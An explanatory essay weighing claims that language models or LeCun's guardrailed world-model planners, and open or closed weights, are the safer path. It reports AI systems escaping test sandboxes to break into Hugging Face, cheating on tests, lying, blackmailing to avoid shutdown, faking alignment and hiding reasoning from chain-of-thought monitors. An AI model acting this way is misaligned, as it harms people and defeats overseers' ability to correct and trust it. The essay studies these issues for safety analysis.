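# AI developers' claims that their own kind of AI is the safe one

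## What it means to call one kind of AI the safe one

In the autumn of 2026, four AI leaders were each recommending a different approach as the safer one. Yann LeCun, the Turing Award winner who chairs the startup AMI Labs, wanted machines that predict the results of their actions and plan within built-in limits. Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, wanted everyone to have powerful AI. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, was promoting models that anyone can download, with secure containers around the software agents that use them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, had warned that downloadable models may carry more risk than those a company keeps to itself.

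Each of them leads a company that gains if people believe him, which is a reason to treat their claims with care but doesn't show that any of them is wrong. A more basic difficulty is that they are often answering different questions. LeCun's advice is mainly about how to build an AI system, while Zuckerberg and Amodei are talking about who should be allowed to hold one. They also mean different harms when they say "safe", and they make stronger claims at some times than at others.

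### Design and release

The design question is whether a language model or a planner built on a world model is safer. Researchers call each of these basic designs a paradigm. The release question is whether developers should release their models with open weights or keep them in closed deployment.

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose internal numbers a computer adjusts during training. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of writing to predict the next piece of a text from everything before it. They then train it further to follow instructions, use tools such as a web browser, and work through a problem in words before answering. This written reasoning is called the chain of thought. ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers one small piece at a time, predicting each piece from all the text so far, including what they have just written.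 To act, the model writes a command and other software carries it out. The further training is the main thing that keeps such a system from harmful acts, along with any filters and barriers its developer puts around it.

A world model predicts how a situation will change if someone takes a given action. *From language models to world models* (Chatellier, 2026), an explainer from the French data protection regulator's research lab, lists examples including programs that simulate video games, generators of 3D scenes and simulators for training self-driving cars. LeCun favours a type called the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts an abstract summary of the future instead of every pixel. In Chatellier's example, such a model can ignore the movement of leaves on a tree and keep only what matters for the task.

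On its own, though, a world model doesn't act. LeCun's safety claim concerns a planner that uses one, a combination he calls objective-driven AI. Take a robot arm that has to put a cup on a table. The planner considers many sequences of movements, runs each through the world model to get a predicted result, and scores the result:

total cost = cost of falling short of the task + cost of breaking a safety rule

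The system then carries out the sequence with the lowest total. The safety term, which is the guardrail objective, becomes very large if a path would swing the arm through the spot where a person is standing, so the planner rejects that path even if it is the quickest. AMI Labs similarly describes its aim as building systems that plan their actions "subject to safety guardrails".

Open and closed releases differ in who holds the weights, the numbers that a network learns in training. Whoever has a copy of the weights has the model. A developer who opens the weights lets anyone download the model, run it and change it. People in the industry often call this "open source", loosely, since the training data and code may stay private. In closed deployment the developer keeps the weights and customers send requests to its service, so the developer can watch for abuse, turn a customer away or withdraw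 the model. Both camps accept that nobody can take back an open release. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter that Huang promoted in July, concedes that published weights are beyond the developer's control. Amodei made the same point three days later in a post for Anthropic.

Either design can go with either release policy. Claude is a closed language model, and Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is an open one. Forlini (2026) reported in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that Kimi K3 is free to download and rivaled the best American models when it came out in July. World models can also be closed or open. The company World Labs offers free and paid versions of Marble, which turns text and photographs into 3D scenes. Chatellier notes that users can download the scenes, but the model stays with the company.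 Marble is not a planner of LeCun's kind, but nothing in a planner's design would prevent its maker from selling access on the same terms. AMI Labs promises open publications and open source.

So evidence on one question may have little bearing on the other. If criminals made heavy use of Kimi K3, that would bear on whether Moonshot should have published the weights, but hardly at all on whether it should have built a planner. A speaker's authority on one question may likewise count for little on the other. LeCun has views on both. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he argued at the VivaTech conference that democracy needs a diversity of AI assistants built on an open foundation model. Someone might find his case for planners convincing and still have no reason to accept his case for openness, which rests on different grounds.

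Anyone who has a planner's weights and the code around it can presumably delete the guardrail term from its score. A developer's claim that its planner is safe could therefore stop being true within a week of release.

Containment belongs to neither question, but it has figured heavily in the public argument. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable" and blamed leaky sandboxes, the computing environments meant to confine software during a test. In *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants 'no incidents' of AI cybersecurity* (Nolan, 2026), Huang similarly said that stronger containment and monitoring would have prevented every incident so far. But engineers can put a good or a bad sandbox around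 any kind of AI, so if LeCun and Huang are right about the cause, the break-in is weaker evidence against language models than LeCun's criticisms of them might suggest.

### Safe from what

The word "safe" can mean protection from at least three harms. One is misalignment, in which a system pursues ends, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. Another is misuse, in which a person uses the system to hurt others. The third is a dangerous concentration of power, in which one company or government becomes able to dominate everyone else. This can happen even if the system works exactly as its owner wishes and nobody breaks a law.

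A system can do well by one of these measures and badly by another. A planner that never broke a guardrail would be free of misalignment, but it would work as reliably for a secret police force as for a hospital if the police wrote its guardrails. AMI Labs uses the word "controllable" beside "safe", but that word doesn't specify who is in control.

Zuckerberg's main worry is the centralization of power. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said it worried him more than any of the specific risks that others were raising. His long August essay, quoted in Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*, proposed "balance of power as the foundation of safety". In his July post for Anthropic, Amodei's primary concern is that authoritarian governments will build stronger models than the United States has. His secondary concern is that people will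 use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models may have serious alignment problems. As part of this secondary concern, he says open weights potentially carry a higher risk than closed models.

Suppose Meta published the weights of a model that was highly skilled in biology. Universities and small countries could run it without asking permission, and no company could cut them off. Someone who wanted to make a pathogen could also run it, after training away its refusals, with no developer watching. If Zuckerberg said the release had made the world safer, meaning that power was less concentrated, and Amodei said it had made the world more dangerous, meaning that misuse was easier, both could be right. A laboratory test could measure how much the model helps an attacker, but not how much extra risk of an attack is worth accepting for a given spread of power,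 which is a question of values.

In other disputes, the two sides do contradict each other. On misuse, the signatories of the July letter hold that open models help defenders find and repair weaknesses, and Amodei replied that the opposite seemed at least as likely. Evidence could in principle settle that question. The two sides also disagree about power. In remarks reported by Fortune (2026), Amodei argued that open models only partly address the concentration of power, because training and running them still takes computing hardware. He most fears power concentrated in the hands of an authoritarian state, and he considers it irrelevant to that danger whether anyone publishes the weights.

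### How much is being claimed

LeCun has made his case for planners in at least three versions, which differ in strength. In a Paris lecture from his years at Meta, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes, he called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design" and contrasted them with language models, which developers make safe by fine-tuning (further training). A Singapore Economic Development Board article on AMI Labs' fundraising quotes him more modestly calling the approach "safer and, in a way, more controllable". He was more modest still in Seoul on 12 October 2026, according to *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. He said there that objective-driven systems could check safety constraints before they act, and that achieving this was not simple but was a problem engineering could solve.

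These are different claims, and different things would show them to be false.

"Safe by construction" means that a system's design rules out the harm. A single system that follows the design and still does the harm would refute the claim. Even if the claim is true, a planner can avoid only the harms that its world model predicts and its guardrails cover.

A developer who claims that one kind of AI is safer than another has to compare the two, and a fair comparison is hard to arrange. A planner that can only move cups will cause fewer disasters than a language model that has a bank's passwords, but that is because of what each system can do and has access to, so it isn't evidence about which design is safer at equal ability. The developer also has to specify which harm is being compared, and the safer system may still be too dangerous to use.

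"A problem we can solve" is a forecast. It can be true even if every present system is unsafe, and no failure today can refute it, since the speaker can always reply that the engineers have not finished. Rivals can usually make the same forecast. The Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, recorded that LeCun himself said at the Seoul event that developers can fine-tune language models, too, so that they don't give dangerous answers. According to 金融界, he added that fine-tuning alone can hardly constrain such a model completely. That is a reason to prefer planners only if guardrails would work better than fine-tuning, which is the comparative claim again.

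Speakers shift between these strengths of claim, often without seeming to notice. AMI Labs writes on its website that it is building systems that "are controllable and safe", using the present tense for a technology still in development. The July letter's signatories write that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to AI safety. Huang dropped that caution when he shared the letter online, writing "Open models strengthen safety and cybersecurity" (reported in Forlini's July article). By October he was telling Fortune that AI was "completely in our control".

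Opponents also treat each other's claims as stronger than they are. The letter's signatories object that closed models are "not inherently safe", which is a fair reply to someone who thinks closed deployment is safe by construction, but Amodei had claimed only that open weights potentially carry more risk. Amodei in turn rejected the idea that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop, but the word "necessarily" is his and doesn't appear in the letter. Each side rebuts a stronger claim than the other made, and the question that matters for policy, how open and closed models compare, gets less attention than it should.

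### The claims side by side

"Don't listen to CEOs," LeCun told Axios in May 2026 (quoted in Capacity, *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’*, 2026), arguing that they have a vested interest in the products they sell. LeCun has one too, since his company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to develop world models, according to Brown University (2026), and names industrial process control, robotics and healthcare among its markets.

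Unusually, Nvidia can give models away and still profit, because people need chips to run them. International Business Times' *Nvidia Unveils New Open-Source AI Model* (2026) opens with a paraphrase of Huang saying that free AI means more demand for chips. Nvidia also sells desktop machines on which companies can run open models "safely and economically", according to its employee Delgado in *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access* (2026). Meta combines the two release policies. It has opened the weights of some of its models, and it plans free and paid tiers for its AI tools, with an auction to set the price of computing power.

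Makers of language models also point out that their systems reason in words, which people can read and check for signs of trouble. Nolan reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned in October of a "tidal wave" of cybersecurity problems from rival open-source models.

| Claimant | Claim | Harm in mind | What it sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of language models | Readable reasoning lets people check the system | Misalignment | Access to language models |
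| AMI Labs (LeCun) | Planning within guardrails is safer | Misalignment | World-model systems for industry, in development |
| Meta (Zuckerberg) | AI in everybody's hands keeps power in balance | Concentration of power | AI tools with paid tiers |
| Nvidia (Huang) | Open weights strengthen safety and security | Mainly misuse | Chips and computers that run models |
| Anthropic (Amodei) | Open weights may carry more risk than closed models | Misuse and misalignment | Access to closed language models |
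| OpenAI (Altman) | Rival open models will bring a wave of attacks | Misuse | Access to closed language models |

OpenAI does not fit neatly into its row. In July, about ten weeks before Altman's warning, it signed a version of the open-weights letter that Microsoft posted. Google signed too. Anthropic was then the only frontier developer that had not signed, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). But all three companies still depend on selling access to closed models.

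## The case that language models are the safer design

Jan Leike has argued, while working at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, that language models are a promising design for safety. He was OpenAI's head of alignment when he wrote *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). By the time he wrote *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he was at Anthropic, where he leads the Alignment Science team. Because his work is on preventing misalignment, his case hardly addresses misuse or the concentration of power.

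The case that he and like-minded researchers make has four premises:

- A model that learns from human writing picks up human concepts, so developers can describe good conduct to it instead of coding it.
- The model reasons in words that people can read.
- When it misbehaves, fairly simple extra training corrects it.
- Models improve gradually enough for developers to find and fix problems as they appear.

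If all this is true, developers have a better chance of keeping a language model aligned than many other kinds of AI. That is a much weaker claim than "safe by construction". Leike himself wrote in 2022 that developers have to demonstrate that each new system is aligned enough.

### Describing good conduct instead of coding it

Leike recalled that a few years before the 2022 post, the most likely route to very capable AI seemed to be training agents in games with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score, and adjusts itself to score higher. An agent trained this way would be good at surviving and winning but would have learned little about what people value, and aligning it would take a lot of work.

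Part of the trouble with training agents by reward is that someone has to decide what to reward. In a 2023 essay, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe an experiment in which researchers wanted an agent to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones. The researchers rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, since a stacked brick sits higher, but the agent learned to flip the red brick over. In 2016, Dario Amodei and a colleague gave an agent in a boat-racing game points for hitting targets along the course. Instead of finishing the race, it circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly.

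The philosophers argue that one can simply tell a language model to "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", because the model can already distinguish stacking a brick from flipping it. In *Frequent arguments about alignment*, an OpenAI cofounder has an imaginary sceptic make a broader version of this argument. The sceptic expects powerful models to learn, among other things, the difference between human smiles and human wellbeing, and so thinks the alignment problem will get easier.

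The claim about concepts has held up. In 2019, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and LeCun were still debating whether anyone could get AI to understand human values, according to *No, alignment isn't solved* in the magazine Transformer. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former safety researcher, told the magazine that models now understand those values "fairly innately" after training on human data.

But a model can understand values without adopting them, just as a good confidence trickster understands honesty. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves mention InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model whose developers trained it to give helpful answers to harmless questions. When somebody asked it how to steal without getting caught, it explained how. It seemed to have learned to be helpful whatever the harm, and it is very unlikely that it answered because it didn't know what theft was.

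Leike put the objection more sharply in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours. He described one system that truly wants to help and another that only pretends to while people are watching, and pointed out that the two look exactly the same to those people. A better grasp of human values would presumably make the pretender more convincing. So this premise shows that developers can tell a language model what they want, but the other premises have to show that the model will want it too.

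Leike's argument applies only partly to LeCun's planner, because he was comparing language models with a different kind of AI. Somebody still has to turn "don't hurt anyone" into an objective that a computer can calculate, and could get it wrong much as the Lego researchers did. But a planner's objective stays separate from what it has learned about the world, so engineers could correct a bad objective without retraining the rest. That is harder with an agent that has learned its goal over many thousands of games.

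### Reasoning in words

If a model might be pretending, reading its thoughts would help. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to think that people can sometimes do this.

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, networks in which information passes upward through a stack of layers each time the model produces a piece of text. A result from a high layer can return to a lower layer for more work only if the model writes it down and then reads it in again at the bottom of the stack. The chain of thought therefore serves as working memory, like the paper someone uses for long multiplication. A transformer can solve easy problems without it, but has to write something down for a sufficiently long series of steps.

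That alone doesn't guarantee that anyone else can follow the notes, since a model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code. But Korbak and colleagues argue that in practice, models learn such strong habits from human text that they use words much as people do.

Proponents also explain why a model's chain of thought might be candid. During training, developers usually reward a reasoning model for its final answer and leave the reasoning ungraded. The reasoning therefore has to help produce the answer, but doesn't have to look helpful or harmless itself. Models have written things like "Let's hack" before cheating on a task. A second AI system can read the chain of thought as it appears and block the planned action or refer it to a person.

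Several changes would weaken or end the safety advantage of readable reasoning. If developers train models much more heavily on outcomes alone, the reasoning may drift away from readable English, as happened in some earlier experiments. If they grade the reasoning itself, perhaps to make it shorter or less offensive, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks right but no longer reflects how it reaches its decisions. Even grading only the answers puts some pressure on the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. The loss would be most complete with new architectures that can do long reasoning in internal numbers without putting any of it into words.

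Some of these changes would also make a model cheaper to run or better at hard problems, so a developer might have commercial reasons to make them. Readable reasoning depends on how companies build and train language models today, and a company could give it up and still sell language models.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Some dangerous acts may need little reasoning. A model might also write harmless-looking notes and do the incriminating part internally, or disguise its thoughts if it knows someone is reading them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic and was one of the paper's 41 authors, was less optimistic a few months later. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he wrote that reading the chain of thought might work to some degree where a model truly needs to write things down, but that it could work in general only through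 an accident of how training generalises.

Twenty-two of the authors worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, which all sell models that reason this way. The two lead authors worked elsewhere, one at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the other at Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour. All the authors signed as individuals. Unlike a sales pitch, the paper also recommends that developers measure how readable their models' reasoning is, publish the results, and consider going back to an earlier version of a model if training has made it harder to monitor. The paper is weaker as a comparison of designs. The authors say that one might hope language models are easier to understand than other approaches to AI, but they don't test language models against any other approach.

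### Goals in a text file

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do not sell AI models. When they wrote their essay, they held posts at the Australian Catholic University and Rutgers, and fellowships at the Center for AI Safety. They entered it in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. The essay is about language agents, which are programs that repeatedly call a language model to pursue a goal.

Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that other researchers had populated with 2023-era agents. Each agent had a written backstory giving its occupation, relationships and goals. The program recorded what the agent observed as plain sentences in a memory file, picked out the important ones, and had the language model write a plan for the next day. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up intending to run in a local election and spent the day asking neighbours for their votes. Anyone could find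 out what Sam was doing by reading the file.

Korbak and colleagues rely on the model's chain of thought to reveal its aims. In a language agent, the aims are stored in a file outside the network, and the surrounding program makes the agent act on them. The philosophers compare this with how we predict what colleagues will do from their beliefs and desires, even though we can't read their neurons.

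Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also tried to quantify the benefit. They started from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of the chance that people lose control of very advanced AI, with catastrophic results, if someone builds it. Carlsmith had multiplied the probabilities of four steps, each assuming the earlier ones had happened. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini lowered three of these probabilities in two versions of the calculation, one with large reductions and one with more cautious ones.

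| Step | Carlsmith | Large reduction | Cautious reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Some systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses control | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four together | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

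The risk falls by a factor of about 200 in one version and about 5 in the other. The arithmetic can't narrow this wide range, because the philosophers used their own judgement to set the size of each reduction. The calculation does show how even moderate improvements at several steps multiply.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought it unlikely that the language model inside an agent would have aims of its own and slip them into the agent's plans. They wrote that nobody tells the model its answers are steering an agent, and that its weights don't change while the agent runs, so it could pursue a long plot only by storing notes in a file that people can read.

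That was a fair description of many agents in 2023, but it fits today's much less well.

Developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning to train language models themselves to act as agents, and Leike reports signs that models can tell when someone is testing them. The philosophers had recommended investing in language agents instead of agents trained by reinforcement learning, but the industry combined the two. This weakens their argument. It also weakens Leike's 2022 comparison, because the language model he preferred now shares a training method with the game-trained agent he was glad to leave behind.

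### Fixes that work, on the seller's own audit

Leike shared some of this worry. In his January 2026 post, he wrote that among the first models trained with heavy reinforcement learning, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most models of that generation would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. He was nervous enough in early 2025 to write an internal memo about it, which he says "didn't age well".

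Leike changed his mind largely because of automated auditing, which uses three AI models. Researchers give an auditing model a scenario, for example that the model being tested is a shopping assistant on the dark web, or that it will be shut down unless it harms people. The auditor then tries to get the tested model to misbehave, and a third model judges the record of what happened. Leike calls the method very imperfect but the best overall measure available.

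On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude models of that May, and Opus 4.5 improved on it in November. Anthropic's researchers used ordinary methods to stop blackmail and similar conduct: they added some examples of good behaviour, practice tasks, and artificial data for the system that assigns rewards. The rate of such conduct fell to essentially zero from Sonnet 4.5 onward.

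Anthropic designed this audit, ran it and reported the results, and it sells the models that did well. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out level with Opus 4.5, which counts against simple favouritism. Leike says the audit has helped guide Anthropic's fixes. In his 2023 interview, he warned against training on the test and said that developers need to keep the methods they use to improve a system separate from those they use to check it. If researchers use an audit to decide what to fix, a better score partly reflects how well they have fixed the things the audit looks for, even if everyone involved is scrupulous.

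A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic found and removed a set of training data that made Opus 4.5 especially prone to this, and the finished model was less aware of being tested and less misaligned. Leike concludes that test awareness explains only a small part of the improvement, though he says he can't speak for other companies' models. One commenter on his post argued that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes, but closely related models checking each other may all miss the same thing.

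The audits are decent evidence that Anthropic can remove bad behaviour once it has found it, but weaker evidence about behaviour nobody thought to look for. The post came out six months before the break-in at Hugging Face.

Leike adds, however, that if simple training can make a model behave well, it can also make one behave badly. He thinks it would be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude that was just as capable. A language model's safety therefore depends a good deal on who can retrain it.

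### Gradual progress and the hard version of the problem

Leike proposes building a model that is as good as human researchers at alignment research and that they can trust to do it well. That model would then work on aligning its successors, so people would not have to work out for themselves how to align a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. The plan relies on research being easier to check than to produce, which was one of his reasons for optimism in 2022, and on each model being only a modest step beyond the last.

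By January 2026 he thought the plan was close to achievable. Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code and doing most of the reading of test records. He expected an automated researcher to arrive through small improvements, so that safeguards could improve along with it. Garriga-Alonso, who left his safety job because he thought current methods would be enough, also expects small steps, because new models need enormous amounts of capital, they improve fairly slowly during training, and progress so far has been smooth. No single model is therefore likely to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, and developers can fail many times and learn from it.

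Leike's own post contains the main objection. He writes that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what their models produce. Once they can't, improving a model will be like raising its score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. He calls this the hard problem and says it is unsolved. His team had also made little progress on difficult tasks with no clear way to grade the answers, despite working on them for much of 2025. He also warns that AI has begun to automate AI research, which could speed up progress and leave less time for corrections. If that happens, the premise that progress will be gradual fails when the plan most depends on it.

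Hubinger develops the same objection. He thinks most current models are pretty well aligned, but the misaligned ones that researchers have caught were easy to catch because they wrote their bad intentions in the chain of thought and hid them poorly. Developers would probably have succeeded against such models whether or not the deeper problem was tractable, so their success is weak evidence that it is.

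Hubinger worries most about training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. Money, influence and staying switched on help with almost any such task, so the training rewards a model for seeking them. He argues that enough of this training may produce an agent with lasting goals of its own. Such an agent would have a reason to act aligned during training, to protect its goals from change, and its developers could then learn nothing from its good behaviour. At the start of 2024 he put the chance that this would prove catastrophic at 20–25%. In late 2025 he thought developers had barely begun such training but were clearly heading towards it.

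He has become less worried about learning from human text, and has lowered his estimate of the chance that this stage alone would produce a catastrophically misaligned model from 5–10% to 1–5%. His view fits the first premise of the case rather well. The stage that gives language models their human concepts looks fairly safe, and most of the danger comes from what companies add afterwards to make the models more useful.

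*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a blog post by an alignment researcher, takes a position between Leike's and Hubinger's. It says models are becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to keep up with the rising stakes. Its most encouraging point is that models have shown little scheming or collusion, so developers can use some of them to monitor others. The author still rejects the idea that current models are aligned well enough to take over the research.

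Some people who don't sell language models have also grown more hopeful about the current approach. According to Transformer, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the British government's research agency ARIA, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction in January 2026 from 40–50% to 5–8%, which is still frighteningly high.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have at stake

Almost everything Anthropic sells relies on language models. Its revenue grew twelvefold to nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and then reached $11.5 billion in a single quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). It went public in November 2026 and raised about $81 billion, more than any company before it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A private share sale and additional stock sold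 in the offering brought the total to $119.5 billion, and the share price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

By 4 December the shares stood 45% above the offer price, which on the same count values Anthropic at roughly $2.2 trillion. Published valuations differ. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gave a lower figure for the first day's close than EconoTimes gave for the offer price, even though the shares had risen.

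OpenAI is larger than it was but under more strain. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026), citing a Wall Street Journal report, put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's own expectations. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) put its operating loss for the latest quarter at $13.5 billion. The company was trying to raise money privately at a reduced target valuation of $1.25 trillion and planned to go public in 2027.

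Both companies would have a lot to lose if customers or regulators decided that planners were the safer design, and OpenAI would have to explain the change to investors it still needs to win over. That is a good reason to examine their favourable claims closely, especially the audit results, which outsiders can't easily check. It is less of a reason to doubt Leike's statement that the hard problem is unsolved, or Hubinger's description of how his employer's methods could fail.

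Optimism about the safety of language models does not depend only on financial interest. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, who have no model to sell, put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment at 1.9% or less in both of their worked examples. Hubinger, who works for Anthropic, put the risk from a single route to such a catastrophe at more than ten times that figure.

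## The case that world models with guardrails are the safer design

Leike is reassured by how readily extra training changes a language model's behaviour, but LeCun thinks safety shouldn't depend on that training. In *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), the slides for a Harvard lecture he gave while still at Meta, he asked for systems that are "controllable & safe" "by design, not by fine-tuning".

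Some of this idea's advantages hold up under scrutiny. But concluding that a system is safe because its guardrail is in the objective requires several assumptions that nobody has yet shown to hold.

### Why LeCun distrusts language models

LeCun's Harvard slides contain a short mathematical argument that language models are not controllable. A model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

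P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a one in a thousand chance of making the answer wrong, a 100-token answer is right about 90% of the time and a 5,000-token answer is right less than 1% of the time. LeCun concluded that this was "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The formula assumes that every token carries the same independent risk and that a model can never recover from a mistake. Models that reason in words often notice an error and go back. LeCun himself opened an April 2026 lecture at Brown University (*World Models*; LeCun, 2026) by asking why AI can write code and win the International Mathematical Olympiad but can't clear the dinner table. Olympiad proofs need long chains of correct steps, so either e is now tiny or the assumptions are wrong. The formula also gives the probability that an answer is correct, not that it's safe. A wrong date may endanger nobody, while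 accurate instructions for making a poison could kill someone.

LeCun makes a better argument in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika. He argues that people can ask infinitely many questions, but developers can fine-tune a model only for the common ones. On the rest, a system that had seemed brilliant may suddenly produce nonsense. LeCun was talking about wrong answers, but the same problem applies to refusals. Even if a developer trains a model to refuse ten thousand dangerous requests, somebody will word one in a way the training didn't cover.

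A world model learns from limited examples too, so it will have its own long tail of situations that it predicts badly. LeCun's design moves the problem from how a system acts to what it predicts. That could still be progress, because prediction is easier to teach. A person usually has to judge whether an answer was good, whereas a system learning to predict can compare its forecast with what happens next. In *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, Dawid and LeCun (2023) estimate that this kind of learning provides millions of bits of information per training sample, compared with 10 to 10,000 bits for samples labelled by people and only a few bits, for some samples, when a system learns from rewards.

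LeCun's remaining argument is that if a system can't predict the consequences of an action, producing that action "might be dangerous", as Brown University reported from his talk there. According to his slides, agents built on language models have "no way to imagine the effect of actions". That claim is too strong, because a language model can write in its chain of thought that deleting a folder would destroy the only backup, and then leave the folder alone. LeCun also acknowledged to Manyika that some systems now generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best, though he called this a very primitive kind of search.

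Still, a language model's basic design does not require it to forecast an action's result before acting, or to choose the action based on that forecast. LeCun's planner has to forecast first, because it chooses its action by comparing forecasts. This requirement seems to be the most defensible meaning of "by design".

### How the planner works

LeCun set out the full architecture in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), which he described as a position paper expressing a vision. For a robot arm, one round of planning would go like this:

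1. The perception module turns camera images into a summary of the current state of the world.
2. The actor module proposes a sequence of movements.
3. The world model predicts the state that would follow each movement.
4. The cost module gives each predicted state a number, which LeCun compares to discomfort, and adds the numbers up.
5. The actor adjusts the sequence to lower the total, and repeats the process until it has a low-cost plan.
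6. The arm carries out only the first movement or first few, and then the whole process starts again with fresh images.

Another module, the configurator, sets up all the others for the task, and a short-term memory stores states and their costs. Control engineers have planned this way for decades and call it model-predictive control. The main difference is that LeCun's system would learn its world model from data such as video. In the older systems, engineers typically write the model's equations and know roughly where the equations stop being accurate.

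The cost module has a fixed half and a trained half. LeCun writes the cost of a state s as

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, which engineers hard-wire and learning can't alter. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* says this cost would measure, for example, damage to the agent and violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints. TC is the critic, a neural network trained to estimate future intrinsic cost.

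In his lectures LeCun uses a simpler picture, with a task cost on the final state and guardrail costs on every state along the way. The planner has to find the actions a₀, a₁, … aₙ₋₁ that minimise

J = T(sₙ) + Σₖ wₖ [Gₖ(s₁) + Gₖ(s₂) + … + Gₖ(sₙ)]

Here T measures how far the final state falls short of the goal, each Gₖ measures how badly a state breaks one safety rule, and the weight wₖ sets how much that rule counts. The world model predicts the states in turn, computing s₁ from the present state and a₀, then s₂ from s₁ and a₁, and so on.

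Suppose the arm has three movements to bring a cup to a mark on a table while a person stands nearby. The task cost is the cup's final distance from the mark, in centimetres. The one guardrail covers a zone of 50 centimetres around the person, and its cost is how many centimetres the arm intrudes, summed over the three predicted states. The direct route takes the arm 20 centimetres from the person once, for a guardrail cost of 30. A detour stays outside the zone but leaves the cup 8 centimetres short. The arm can also stay where it is, with the cup 100 centimetres from the mark.

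| Plan | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total if w = 10 | Total if w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 0 | 30 | 300 | 6 |
| Detour | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Stay still | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The planner takes the detour when the guardrail has a weight of 10 in the objective, but goes straight through the zone when the weight is 0.2.

A weight that works in one situation can fail in another. If a box blocks the detour, the planner with a weight of 10 correctly stays still, because staying still has a total cost of 100 and the direct route has a total cost of 300. But if the cup holds urgent medicine and somebody has multiplied the task cost by ten to reflect that, staying still has a total cost of 1,000, so the planner takes the direct route.

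Engineers can prevent this by turning the guardrail into a hard limit, so that the planner rejects any plan with a guardrail cost above zero. LeCun's slides mention both "guardrail costs" and "safety constraints", and the difference matters because no task, however important, can override a hard limit. But a hard limit may leave the system with nothing it is allowed to do, which is fine for a robot arm holding a cup but not for a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

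### From a guardrail to a safe system

LeCun's argument becomes easier to assess with its assumptions written out:

1. Every action the system takes comes from the search.
2. The search rejects any plan predicted to break a guardrail, however much the task is worth.
3. The guardrails measure what people mean by harm.
4. The world model is right about the harm that the chosen plan would do.
5. No serious harm comes after the last predicted state, unless the critic foresees it.
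6. Therefore, the system does no serious harm.

The conclusion follows if all five assumptions are true. Engineers can make the second one true with hard limits, as long as nothing else in the system can loosen those limits, but the other four are harder to make true.

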